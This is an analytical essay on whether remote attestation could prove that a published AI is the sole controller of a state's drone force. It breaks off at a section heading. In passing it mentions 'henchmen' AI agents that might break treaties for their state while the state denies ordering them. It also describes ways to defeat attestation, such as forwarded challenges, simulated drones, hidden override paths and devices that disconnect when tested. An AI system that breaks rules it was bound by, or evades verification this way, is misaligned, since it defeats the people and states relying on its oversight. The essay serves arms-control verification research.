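# Proving that an attested military AI is the only system controlling the forces

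## What attestation proves about a military AI, and what it leaves open

Remote attestation is a computer security technique in which a machine signs a report of the software it has loaded, so that someone elsewhere can check what it is running. Companies that rent servers from a cloud provider use it to confirm that the provider has started their program and not an altered copy. A state could publish the artificial intelligence (AI) system that decides how its armed forces act, and use attestation to let a rival confirm that a particular machine has loaded that system.

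The attestation report would describe a computer. It can settle questions about the weapons, which are what worry the rival, only if the weapons obey that computer and nothing else can command them. When both conditions hold, the AI has exclusive control of the forces. No state has publicly tried to prove this to another. The evidence on whether a state could do so comes mostly from computer security, control engineering, game theory and arms control, and it only partly applies to armed forces.

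Suppose State A announces that an AI system controls its 1,000 armed drones, and publishes the system's code and trained parameters. Under the published rules, the drones stay on State A's side of the border unless State B's forces cross it, in which case the drones strike back. State A, the declaring state, offers an attestation of the machine, and State B, the verifier, has to decide whether to believe the announcement. The attested system is the published AI running on the machine that produced the attestation report.

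### Why a state would disclose the AI that directs its forces

States normally keep rules of this kind secret, since an enemy who knows them can plan around them. State A reveals its rules in the hope that State B will believe its promises and threats. A promise not to attack and a threat to retaliate both depend on what leaders choose later, which no rival can inspect in advance. If a fixed procedure makes the choice instead, and State B can read that procedure, State B has something to rely on besides State A's word.

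The essay *freeing thucydides*, posted on the web forum LessWrong, suggests that this could help great powers avoid war. (The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war between a rising power and a declining one.) Following the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, the essay observes that rivals could almost always find a settlement that both would prefer to war. They fight anyway, partly because neither can commit itself to keeping the settlement and partly because each hides the information needed to find it. Contracts within a country are credible because the state punishes people who break them, but great powers have no such enforcer above them. The essay argues that an AI in charge of weapons might fill this gap because it could come with strong guarantees that it will follow a given set of rules and keep following them.

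The essay calls its argument speculative and concedes that "every verification mechanism is itself something that must be verified". It argues that an agreement needs only enough verification, since the alternative may be so bad that both sides will accept some doubt. That seems right, but how much doubt is tolerable depends on what the doubt is about, and doubt about who commands 1,000 armed drones is serious.

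*Treaty-Following AI*, a more modest proposal from international law, leaves states in charge and constrains the AI agents that work for them. An agent carries out its instructions except where doing so would breach a treaty that the states have designated. In one possible design, the agent writes out its reasoning before it acts. It looks for treaty provisions that its plan might violate, weighs the plausible readings of each, estimates the risk of a breach, and refuses if the risk is too high. Agents without such limits, which the article calls "henchmen", might break a treaty to their state's advantage while the state denied having ordered it, and other governments would find it hard to tell whether that was true. Military systems are among the uses the article mentions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of verification methods, raises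 a similar idea. According to the survey, the AI systems of 2025 could probably be designed to refuse treaty violations, given a few years of research and substantial effort, but doing the same for later systems might be extremely difficult.

*Treaty-Following AI* raises two problems that apply to State A's drones. First, even if states publish the instructions that govern their agents, each must still check that the other's agents "are—and remain—deployed" with those instructions. Second, a state could evade the arrangement by giving the forbidden work to agents in a different government department. Attestation does much to solve the first problem but does not address the second.

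### How a machine proves what it has loaded

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general architecture for remote attestation. It was written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) gives a worked example, describing the version that the chip maker AMD builds into its server processors. Intel's and Arm's designs differ from AMD's mostly in naming and in details of firmware, the low-level software that ships with the chip.

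Attestation starts from a root of trust, a component that State B has to trust without any evidence from the component itself. On AMD's chips this is a small separate processor that starts before the main ones. Each chip receives its own secret values during manufacture, fixed in microscopic fuses in the silicon. The small processor derives a signing key from those secrets and its firmware version, and by design no software can read the secrets. AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key, signed by an intermediate key that AMD's root key has signed. A valid signature therefore shows that a genuine AMD chip made it.

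**The hash.** A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, in such a way that changing a single byte produces a different number. Two different files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, impossible to find. AMD's small processor computes a running hash as the machine loads its initial memory, one block ("page") at a time:

dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, H(pᵢ), aᵢ, tᵢ, vᵢ)

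Here H is the hash function, pᵢ the contents of page i, aᵢ its address, tᵢ its type and vᵢ its permissions. Each hash uses the previous one as input, so the final hash depends on every page and on the order of loading. Loading the same code at a different address also changes the result.

The hash calculation stops once the machine has started, so the hash doesn't cover anything the machine later reads from a disk or fetches over a network. This matters for AI because a model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that training produced, and the machine typically loads these from large files after it has started. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which the attested software already contains the expected hashes of the weight files, and a loader checks the files against them before the model can start. *Trusted Model Environment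 for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which the machine hashes the weights at startup and signs the result for the verifier to compare.

AI models also run mostly on specialised chips rather than on the main processor. On the Nvidia hardware in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the verifier gets one report covering the software on the processor and another from the AI chip. Encryption protects the links between the chips. Attestation can therefore cover all of a large model, even when it runs on several chips.

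State A could save a good signed report in January and send it again in June after changing the software. To prevent this, State B sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted, which the machine has to include in its report. AMD's report format reserves 64 bytes for such data. If the report comes back with the nonce and a valid signature, the chip must have signed it after State B chose the number.

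The signed report is about a kilobyte long. It contains the hash, the nonce, the firmware version, an identifier for the chip and various settings. One setting shows whether the machine permits debugging, which would let an outsider look inside the running program.

State B first traces the certificates back to a copy of AMD's root key that it already holds, and checks that AMD has not revoked any of them. It then checks the signature, the nonce and the settings. Finally, to link the report to what State A disclosed, State B builds the published code itself, computes the hash, and checks that it matches the one in the report. The build must be identical to the last byte, so even a timestamp that the compiler leaves in the program will cause a mismatch.

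Attestation depends on secure hardware, and researchers have broken commercial attestation hardware, in some cases badly enough to forge reports. Present designs also rely on whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically, and here that is State A, the party under suspicion. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose open designs in sealed enclosures that could resist tampering even by a government. They are confident that some version is feasible, though early ones may have to compromise on security. The discussion below assumes that attestation succeeds, meaning that the hardware is sound, State B trusts its maker, and the report is valid.

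### What State B learns from a valid report

State B now knows which code and weights the machine loaded. This is more than it could learn from any speech or treaty text, but it still does not know how the software will behave. If the software contains a hidden flaw or a back door, the hash will still match, because the flaw is part of what State A published. State B can search the published code for these problems. Weights are harder to study, and *freeing thucydides* acknowledges that inspecting them does not reveal how a model will behave.

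State B also knows which chip signed the report, provided it refuses reports signed with the alternative key that AMD offers cloud companies, which conceals the individual chip. But the report doesn't show where the chip is. It may be in State A's command centre or in a laboratory with no connection to the air force. A nonce doesn't resolve this, because State A can forward the challenge to the chip wherever it is.

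The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the hash dates from when the machine loaded the software, perhaps weeks earlier. If an intruder took over the running program in the meantime, the hash would stay the same. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence. A verifier can get more recent evidence by asking more often, but cannot remove this gap. The report also doesn't oblige State A to keep the machine running. Asad and colleagues state that the technology does not guarantee availability, since whoever operates the host can stop the program at any time, so State A could answer State B's challenge and switch the system off a minute later.

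### What the report does not cover

The report doesn't show that the AI's output reaches a weapon. Once an order to a drone leaves the protected machine, it passes through network equipment, radio transmitters and the drone's own electronics, all of which belong to State A and none of which the hash covers. State A might try to fill this gap by having the attested software sign a list of the 1,000 drones it commands. The format allows this, because the software can commit to any document by putting its hash in the 64 free bytes. State B could then be sure that the published program produced the list. But the program's only information about the drones comes from messages that arrive over State A's network, and a simulator could send the same messages.

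*RFC 9334* includes a case in which attestation protects physical equipment. An organisation that runs a power grid or a chemical plant can have its equipment accept commands only from machines that have passed attestation. The same engineering may well work for drones, but State B can't trust it as easily as the plant's owner can. The owner wants the restriction to work and controls the equipment that enforces it, while State B needs a restriction enforced by equipment that State A controls.

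The attestation report also doesn't show whether the forces can take orders from other sources. A drone that accepts commands from the attested system may also accept them from a second ground station, an officer with an older radio set, or a program already stored on board. None of these would change the report State B receives, however often it repeats the challenge, because attestation measures only the machine that answers.

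Moving the attestation hardware into the weapon would bring the evidence closer to what State B cares about. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips inside drones could verify claims about how the drones' AI is configured, such as the limits on its behaviour, though they label this idea more speculative than the rest of their proposal. They add that someone would have to ensure that the chip cannot be swapped out when a conflict begins, which they call "a very difficult problem". Otherwise, a drone that passed every check in peacetime could fight with a different chip.

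## What it means to be the only controller

A controller of a weapon is any person, machine or program whose orders the weapon would carry out, even if they never give any. Suppose an officer in State A has an old radio set that can launch the drones, but has never used it and doesn't intend to. The officer is still a controller, and State B would want to know about the radio because the drones would take off if the officer used it.

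Control in this sense is a disposition, a property that concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object can have a disposition without ever showing it. State A could hand over a complete log of every order its drones have ever received, and the officer's radio would not appear in it.

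Political philosophers disagree about how much unused power matters. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* discusses Gerald Gaus's example of a former Soviet general who secretly maintains a battery of working nuclear missiles as a hobby. On one theory of freedom, people are unfree whenever someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Gaus thought it absurd that a general he had never heard of could make him less free, but he granted that the missiles made him a little less secure, and State B cares about security.

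A rule in drone software usually determines who is a controller. MAVLink, a communication protocol for drones, includes a message that a drone sends to accept or refuse a ground station's request for control. The drone can refuse because the station sent the wrong passkey or because another station already has control. In the second case, the refused station isn't a controller yet, but it may become one as soon as the other station releases control.

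### Exclusive control as a statement about a set

For a weapon w, a function f and a time t, let C(w, f, t) be the set of everything whose order to perform f the weapon would carry out at time t. The attested system, written a, has exclusive control if

C(w, f, t) = {a} for every w in W, f in F and t in T

W is the set of weapons the claim covers, F the set of functions, and T the period. The claim fails if the set of controllers contains anything besides the attested system, or if it is empty, as it would be for a drone that nothing controls.

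The definition treats functions separately because a weapon may take different orders from different sources. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) describes a software checkpoint inside a weapon that lets a navigation AI send target coordinates but blocks an instruction to fire. That AI would be a controller for aiming but not for firing. Mittelsteadt's aim is to prove that an AI does *not* control the use of force, which is the reverse of State A's problem, but the same method applies. Inspectors trace where the weapon's instructions could come from and assume that any source they can't examine could be the forbidden controller.

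F has to include changes to the drone's own software and keys, because anyone who can load a new key can add a controller for every other function.

### Four claims State A might make

State A could mean several things when it says that the attested system is in charge. In rising order of strength, they are:

1. Obedience: the drones carry out the attested system's orders.
2. An undisturbed test: in addition, nothing else directed the drones during a test.
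3. Present exclusivity: in addition, nothing else could have directed them.
4. Lasting exclusivity: in addition, nothing else will be able to direct them later.

Suppose State B watches the attested system send 50 drones to the coast, while an officer has a radio that can also steer them. The drones go, so they are obedient. The test is undisturbed if the officer leaves the radio in a cupboard all day, but not if the officer uses it to steer a drone around a storm. Even if the test is undisturbed, present exclusivity is false because the radio would have worked. State A could make present exclusivity true by destroying the radio and erasing its key from every drone. Lasting exclusivity would still be false if a technician loaded a new key a month later. As Mittelsteadt warns, an inspection of a weapon, like an attestation report, can be out of date as soon as it ends.

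Computer scientists have studied the difference between an undisturbed test and present exclusivity under the name of noninterference. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, defines this as the requirement that one party's actions never make any difference to what another party observes. Researchers devised it to protect secrets, but it also fits the officer and the drones. For a drone whose software involves no randomness, an adapted version of one of Finkbeiner's formulas would be:

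for all runs π and π′, if a(π) = a(π′) and e(π) = e(π′), then d(π) = d(π′)

A run is one possible history of the drone. In each run, a stands for the orders from the attested system, e for the drone's starting state and legitimate influences such as the weather, and d for what the drone does. For the attested system to be the only controller, any two runs with the same a and e must also have the same d, whatever the officer does in each.

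The condition compares runs, so no single run can establish it. *Hypercontracts* (2021) explains, for a similar property, that two runs are enough to refute it. State B could compare a flight in which the officer stayed silent with one in which the officer called. But it would have to know about the officer, and however many pairs matched, others would remain untested. If State B had a complete finite model of the drone, a computer could check every run, and Finkbeiner reports that conditions of this form are among those that take the least computation to check. State B would then have to show that the real drone matched the model.

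The step from being the only controller now to remaining the only one also has a counterpart in computer security. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved two properties of seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that decides what other programs may do), and had a computer check the proof. Integrity means that no program can change data without permission. Authority confinement means that programs cannot gain or spread permissions beyond what a written policy allows. Integrity alone is not enough, because a program that lacks permission now might acquire it later.

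The proof of authority confinement doesn't cover trusted components with enough authority to break the policy. In the paper's example, a device connects one terminal to networks of different secrecy levels, and a small program inside the device has access to all of them. Someone has to verify that program separately. State A's maintenance crews would pose the same problem, and they are harder to verify than a program.

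*Protection in operating systems* models how users of a computer acquire rights, and proves that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a user could ever obtain a particular right. Such algorithms do exist for restricted kinds of system. State A should therefore keep its rules for changing keys few and rigid, so that State B may be able to check what rights they could eventually give someone.

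### Fire paths and stop paths

A fire path is a route that can make a weapon act, and the officer with the radio has one. A commander who can ground the drones but not launch them has a stop path, which can only prevent a weapon from acting.

The commander's power to ground the drones doesn't affect State A's promise to leave State B alone, since grounded drones can't attack, but it weakens State A's threat to strike back, because State B might hope that the commander would use it. State A can still truthfully claim exclusive control over launching and firing, provided it says the claim covers only those functions. The two states may well accept some controls that can only stop the drones, particularly if the law requires that a human be able to intervene.

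Commercial law has a looser idea of exclusivity. The New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record*, a section of the state's commercial code, treats a person's power over an electronic record as potentially exclusive even if someone else shares it. The power generally stops being exclusive if the person needs the other's participation while the other can act alone. Under this rule, the attested system's power to launch would count as exclusive even if the officer could launch too, as long as each could act without the other. That may suit property, but State B is worried precisely about a second party that can launch alone. The statute also allows a record system to be programmed to transfer control to someone else. In a drone, such a program could be a fallback controller that stays inactive until some condition is met.

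A stop path can let someone direct force as well as prevent it. If the attested system proposes strikes on ten targets and the commander can cancel each one separately, the commander can choose the target by cancelling the other nine. And if a drone carries a program that takes over and can fire when the radio link fails, anyone who can cut the link can activate that program, so the stop path is also a fire path.

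### Where a second controller could be

Second controllers differ in their position relative to the attested system, who holds them and what triggers them. This table shows some of the possible combinations.

| Position | Example | Possible holder | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the attested system | A second ground station with valid keys | A separate military command | An order from its operators |
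| Above it | A terminal that can replace its orders | Political or military leaders | A crisis |
| Between it and the drone | A program in a radio relay that can alter messages | A foreign intruder or a contractor | A date or a coded message |
| Inside the drone | A program that takes over guidance | The manufacturer, or State A | Loss of the radio link |

Inspectors decide where to look based on where another controller could sit. Who holds that controller matters because State A may not know about one that a manufacturer or an intruder has installed, so its declaration could be honest and still false. A test can miss a controller if it doesn't reproduce the condition that triggers it.

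An officer who can forge reports to the attested system also counts as a controller above it. Under the published rules, the drones strike if State B's forces cross the border, so a convincing false report of a crossing would have the same effect as an order to fire. State B could also cause a strike by actually crossing, but that would not make it a controller, because the system would be following its published rules.

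### Hard cases

Suppose a program in a radio relay forwards every order from the attested system for three years, then sends an order of its own. It was a controller from the day someone installed it, because the drones would have carried out whatever it sent. It is less clear whether the drones were obeying the attested system during those three years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar puzzle, in which a styrofoam dish isn't fragile but still breaks whenever someone strikes it, because a man who hates styrofoam hears the blow and tears the dish apart. The philosopher David Lewis answered that a fragile thing has to break through a direct and standard process. Similarly, a drone obeys the attested system only if the system's orders reach it by the declared route and nothing along that route can replace them.

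Philosophers dispute whether an electrical wire is really dead if an attached device makes it live whenever something is about to touch it. A drone might likewise not respond to the officer's radio until an onboard program recognised the officer's call and switched the receiver on. State B can count the officer as a controller without settling the philosophical question, because the drone would launch when the officer called. The opposite device, which makes a live wire dead at the moment of contact, is more worrying for an inspector, because a drone built on that principle could disconnect its second controller whenever it detected a test.

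A technician with physical access to a drone may be able to change its software but not order a launch, and so is a controller for software changes. State A could lock the software so that only the attested system can approve changes. To get around the lock, the technician would have to open the drone and replace parts, which takes longer and leaves more traces.

The definition fits soldiers less well. A ground crew that might refuse to load weapons has a stop path, and a crew that can launch drones by hand has a fire path. But soldiers commanded by the attested system would probably also obey a general, and no engineer can remove that disposition. Their willingness to obey also varies by soldier and by order, whereas something either belongs to a set or doesn't. State A can reasonably claim exclusive control only over uncrewed weapons whose human attendants have at most a stop path.

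Finally, State A might have 200 undeclared drones in a hangar, in addition to the 1,000 it declared. Its statement about the declared drones could be entirely true and still give State B little reassurance. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, verifies both the correctness and the completeness of states' declarations. Proof of exclusive control over W addresses correctness, but State B would need separate evidence of completeness, meaning that W includes all of State A's drones. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, identify the same limit in verifying AI development, where special chips in some data centres provide no evidence about what happens in others.

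### Whether literal exclusivity is attainable

State A owns the drones and employs people who know how they work, so given enough time it can replace the electronics in every drone. If F includes rebuilding the drone, State A is always in the set, and the claim of lasting exclusivity is false. Giving the drones to a neutral custodian would put the custodian in the set instead. A trusted chip inside the weapon would help only if State A could not easily replace it, and Aarne and Petrie leave open how another state could confirm this without learning too much about the weapon. Even a good solution would probably make replacing the chip slow and conspicuous rather than impossible.

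State B therefore has to settle for less. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* explains that the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose theory Gaus was attacking, thinks freedom requires ruling out even the possibility that someone will abuse a power that already exists. Powers that might emerge later matter to him only if they are likely enough. On this approach, State B would insist that nobody else can make a declared drone fire without rebuilding it, and would treat rebuilding as a future risk. The line between existing and new powers is partly a matter of choice, so the states would have to agree on it. Typing in a passkey clearly uses an existing power and refitting a drone in a factory creates a new one, but an hour's work with a screwdriver could count as either.

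For the future risk, Mittelsteadt quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Nitze considered verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit.

State B could reasonably seek good evidence that only the attested system can now make the declared drones launch or fire, and that any undeclared drones are too few to matter militarily. It could also seek good reason to expect that it would notice an attempt to add another controller early enough to respond. Whether it could respond in time depends partly on conversion time, the time State A needs to put its forces under a different controller. State A could end the inspections and break its commitment at any moment. Aarne and Petrie think that verification of military systems could still be stable if both states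 want it and each can respond in kind when the other backs out.

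## Why a hidden second controller weakens a commitment

State A publishes its rules so that State B will rely on them. Game theorists have studied a similar arrangement, in which each player hands its decision to a program that the other can read. Their results show how much State A could gain from publishing its rules, but they assume that the program alone determines what the player does. A hidden controller would make that assumption false.

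### Programs that read each other

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model of two rivals who would both benefit from restraint but can't trust each other. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain themselves or to arm. Each gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both arm. If only one arms, it attacks and gets 5, while the other gets −20. Whatever B does, A gets more by arming (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than −20), and the same is true for B. Both therefore arm and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

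Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changes the game by having each player submit a computer program that makes the choice. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that other programs can read. Each state can therefore submit this one:

If the other state's program is identical to this one, restrain. Otherwise, arm.

When both states submit this program, the texts match and each state gets 3. If State A submits anything else, the texts differ, State B's program arms, and State A gets 1 at best. Neither state can gain by changing its program while the other keeps its own, so the pair is an equilibrium. This equilibrium doesn't depend on a court or on future dealings between the two states.

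Tennenholtz also proves a general result for games with any number of players. Each player has a threat point, the lowest payoff the others can force on it however well it plays. Any outcome that the players can bring about and that gives each of them at least its threat point is the result of some program equilibrium. Each program contains a punishment for every player, and if one player's program differs from the rest, the others carry out that player's punishment. Economists already had similar theorems for repeated games, where the punishment comes in later rounds, but one round is enough when the programs can read each other.

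Rival states are unlikely to run identical military software, and a single changed character would make both of these programs arm. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that use mathematical logic to reason about what the other program will do. Their programs can cooperate with programs written differently, but never with one that defects.

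### The assumption that the program makes the move

Tennenholtz's proof compares what State A would get from submitting one program or another. Tennenholtz states that the strategies the programs choose "are assumed to be executed", and that the computer running the programs is not necessarily the authority that carries out their choices.

Suppose State A submits the matching program but keeps an officer with a radio that can launch the drones. Both programs find that the texts match and restrain, and then the officer launches the drones. State A gets 5 and State B gets −20, although nothing in the file State B read was false. The more sophisticated programs of Barasz and colleagues would fail in the same way. They would correctly prove that State A's program restrains, but the proof would not cover the officer.

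The program contains a promise (restrain if the texts match) and a threat (otherwise, arm). The officer can use the radio to break the promise. A commander who could secretly ground the drones might not carry out the threat if doing so would hurt State A. In the prisoner's dilemma it wouldn't, because State A is better off arming against a state that arms. But the punishments in Tennenholtz's general result can hurt whoever carries them out, as can retaliation after an attack.

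Attestation lets State B read the program that State A submitted, but only exclusive control ensures that the drones do what the program chooses.

### Secret delegates

A program that chooses on a state's behalf is a kind of delegate, and economists have studied how hiring a delegate can make a threat believable. The idea goes back at least to Thomas Schelling's work in 1960. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates it with a bargaining game. A proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keeps the rest. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Since $1 is better than nothing, the responder will accept the low offer, so the proposer makes it. But if the responder hires an agent whose contract pays only for rejecting the low offer or accepting the high one, a proposer who can read that contract will offer $5.

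If the proposer can't read the contract, the agent might have different instructions. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that a hidden contract can't serve as a commitment if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and if principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. The game then has the same equilibrium outcomes with agents as without them. Katz thinks these conditions typically fail. When they do, a term the principal included for ordinary reasons, such as motivating the agent or sharing risk, may also commit the agent in dealings with the rival.

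Later papers found more ways for secret delegation to work. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes cases where it helps even though the principal could have played the game personally. In Koçkesen and Ok's version, the proposer can see that it faces an agent but can't see the contract. Agents cost money, so the proposer may reason that nobody would hire one just to accept a low offer. A proposer who is at least 80% sure that the contract is tough will offer $5, because a low offer would then earn the proposer at most 0.2 × $5 = $1 on average, and the $5 offer earns $1 for certain.

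*Unobservable Contracts as Precommitments* (Koçkesen 2007) extends the analysis to sequential games in which both players can sign secret contracts with agents. These contracts can sustain any outcome of the original game that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, provided neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. This holds even if the outcome depends on threats that the players would not carry out in person. Some of these outcomes are better for both players than the one they would reach without agents, so secret delegation can support cooperation as well as hard bargaining.

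These theorems show what players could come to expect of each other, but real players may expect something else. In an experiment reported in *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), responders who used an unobserved delegate ended up with a smaller share. Proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer, the opposite of the inference Koçkesen and Ok consider reasonable.

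### How well these models fit a military controller

In Koçkesen and Ok's model, the rival sees who is playing but not the instructions, whereas attestation lets State B read the instructions in full but doesn't show whether the attested system is the one playing. Katz's result and its exceptions therefore don't apply directly to State A. State B also can't infer that State A means to use the attested system because it paid for one, since a state that planned to deceive its rival would have an excellent reason to do the same.

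Fershtman and Kalai's model is closer to this case because the principal can take over the game. They find that the benefit of delegating depends on whether the principal gives the agent incentives or instructions, whether the game might be repeated, and how likely the rival is to observe the delegation. The attested system works under instructions. Inspections would make the rival more likely to observe the delegation, but a devastating surprise attack might keep the game from being repeated.

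An override path most closely resembles a contract that the principal can renegotiate. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, point out that a contract changes the outcome only by making the agent do something the principal would not want when the time comes to act. At that point, both gain by rewriting the contract. If they can do so freely, the agent always does what the principal then wants, and the original contract makes no difference even if the rival has read it. In the bargaining game, the responder would rewrite the agent's contract as soon as the low offer arrived. A secret override path gives State A's leaders the same freedom to change what their forces do.

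Commitment can survive if rewriting is difficult. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's model, it is difficult because the principal can't see what the rival has done, and so can't tell whether the agent's proposed change is a good one. This preserves the commitment in a bargaining game much like the one above, but not in another very similar-looking game. They also describe earlier work in which a principal publishes a contract and may then change it in secret, which is nearly the same as State A's position. Whether the published contract still has any effect depends on the details of the game, including whether each side's actions help or harm the other. For drones, rewriting would have to be physically difficult, for example because it requires replacing a lock, which takes weeks.

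None of these models includes a controller that the principal doesn't know about. If a foreign intruder has hidden a program in State A's radio relay, State A's incentives don't predict what the program will do. The agents in the models are also people who bargain over money, which software does not do. The theory's reasoning about renegotiation carries over best. A commitment comes under pressure when keeping it would hurt the party that made it, and a hidden controller matters if someone can use it then.

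Some evidence suggests that people will falsely claim to have delegated a decision. Sutan and Vranceanu (2016), in *Lying about delegation*, ran a bargaining experiment with 255 students at a French business school. A proposer could let a third player choose the offer. In two versions of the game, the proposer could instead make a low offer and tell the responder, who had no way to check, that the third player had chosen it. The proposer paid the third player a small fee to go along with this. Proposers told this lie 43% of the time in one version and 53% in the other, where the third player could refuse to take part and did so in 19% of cases. In both versions, lying earned proposers more on average than any other choice.

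Participants earned between 8 and 12 euros, and nobody punished the liars, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how often a state would lie. Sutan and Vranceanu suggest that even a small expected punishment might discourage some people. But an announcement that a machine is in charge isn't very credible by itself when the announcer can gain by lying and nobody can check.

### A promise of restraint

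How much doubt can State B accept? Take State A's promise first, and suppose State B has verified that the published program will restrain if State B does. Let q be the probability that a hidden fire path exists and that someone uses it. If State B restrains, it gets 3 with probability 1 − q and −20 with probability q. If it arms, it gets 1. So it should restrain only if

3(1 − q) − 20q ≥ 1

This simplifies to 3 − 23q ≥ 1, so q can be at most 2/23, or about 8.7%.

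State B might still restrain even if it thinks a hidden fire path quite likely exists, as long as it thinks State A would probably never use it. If the chance that the path exists is 20%, State B would still restrain with the chance of someone using an existing path as high as 43%. But even if State A has no hidden path, State B will arm if it believes q is 10%. State A's program will then arm in response, and each state will get a payoff of 1 instead of 3. An honest State A therefore has a reason to want better verification too.

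*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) derives a threshold of the same kind for a state considering preventive war against a rival that is about to gain overwhelming power from advanced AI and promises not to abuse it. If war would harm the state by c and domination by its rival would harm it by V, the state should refrain from war only if the probability of domination is at most c/V. For example, if domination would be ten times as bad as war, the limit is 10%.

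In that model, the doubt arises because a restrained government may later turn aggressive, either under new leaders or because the old ones change their minds. State A's leaders might keep a fire path and sincerely intend never to use it, but State B's estimate has to account for their successors. If the payoffs cover a long agreement, a 1% chance each year that someone uses the path would raise q above 8.7% in the tenth year.

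### A threat of retaliation

State A's published rules also say that the drones will strike back if State B's forces cross the border. Suppose State B is thinking of attacking, and count its payoff from leaving things as they are as 0. Let s be the probability that a hidden stop path exists and that someone uses it to cancel the retaliation. State B gains 5 if the retaliation is cancelled and loses 20 if it isn't. An attack is worthwhile only if

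5s − 20(1 − s) > 0

This simplifies to 25s > 20, so deterrence fails only if State B thinks cancellation is more than 80% likely. State B could still decide not to attack even if it believed that State A's leaders would probably lose their nerve.

The leaders might well want to cancel. Once an attack has happened, striking back may bring more destruction and recover nothing, so they are in the same position as the responder who has just received a low offer. If they would want to retaliate anyway, a stop path does little to weaken the threat.

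The two thresholds differ so much because State B wants to avoid the loss of 20 in both cases. It suffers that loss if it relies on a false promise, so a small doubt is enough to make it arm. It also suffers that loss if it ignores a genuine threat, so it attacks only if it is nearly sure the threat is empty.

Fire paths raise q and stop paths raise s, so the promise and the threat require different inspections. If State B mainly wants reassurance that State A won't attack, inspectors should concentrate on fire paths and need strong evidence about them, but weaker evidence about stop paths is enough. With these payoffs, State A could even announce that it keeps an emergency stop in case the AI malfunctions. If State B thought there was a 50% chance that the leaders would use it to cancel retaliation, it would still expect to lose 7.5 by attacking.

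### How the thresholds move with the payoffs

The numbers above are invented, and real governments would struggle to put figures on such outcomes. The general formulas show which way the thresholds move. If mutual restraint is worth R to State B, mutual arming is worth M, and betrayal costs it L, State B restrains only if

q ≤ (R − M) / (R + L)

If a successful attack gains G and retaliation costs L, deterrence fails only if

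s > L / (G + L)

The table changes one payoff at a time.

| Commitment | Payoffs for State B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | As above | Restrains if q is at most 8.7% |
| Promise | Betrayal costs 100 instead of 20 | At most 1.9% |
| Promise | Betrayal costs only 5 | At most 25% |
| Promise | Mutual arming gives −5 instead of 1 | At most 35% |
| Threat | As above | Attacks if s is above 80% |
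| Threat | Retaliation costs 100 instead of 20 | Above 95% |
| Threat | A successful attack gains 60 instead of 5 | Above 25% |
| Threat | Not attacking gives −10 instead of 0 | Above 40% |

More destructive weapons widen the gap between the thresholds because they make promises harder to believe and threats harder to ignore. But promises don't always require more certainty than threats. If State B expects an arms race to be ruinous, it may accept a one-in-three chance of betrayal to avoid one. *freeing thucydides* argues for accepting imperfect verification in this situation. A state with a lot to gain from attacking, or that expects to suffer badly if it waits, may attack even when cancellation is less likely than not.

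A hidden fire path can also weaken the threat. Patell and Guest note, following Schelling, that deterrence requires both a credible threat if the adversary attacks and credible restraint if it doesn't. If State B fears that State A will attack anyway with probability q, waiting is worth −20q rather than 0. If striking first would remove this danger, the deterrence threshold falls from 80% to 0.8(1 − q), which is 60% when q is 25%.

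The calculations treat q as fixed, but it depends partly on how State B behaves. If State B would show restraint no matter what the inspectors reported, State A would have more reason to build a hidden fire path. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2023) finds a related effect in a game where the responder sees the proposer's offer only imperfectly. The responder must sometimes reject offers, even when each player knows what the other wants, and rejection becomes more likely as the offer becomes harder to see. State B may similarly have to refuse some honest promises to discourage dishonest ones. A search that finds no second controller would lower q, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. In a version of Wolitzky's game where the players take turns making offers, a player does better when the other side can see its offers more precisely. State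 A may likewise do better by making its forces easier to inspect.

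## Testing whether the forces obey the attested machine

Obedience is the weakest of the four claims State A might make about its drones, and the easiest to test. State A runs the command centre, the radio network and the drones, so if State B only asked the attested system to send a drone somewhere and watched it go, a different machine could have given the order. A useful test has to connect one particular machine to the movement of one particular drone without relying on anything between them that State A could fake.

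### Which machine is answering

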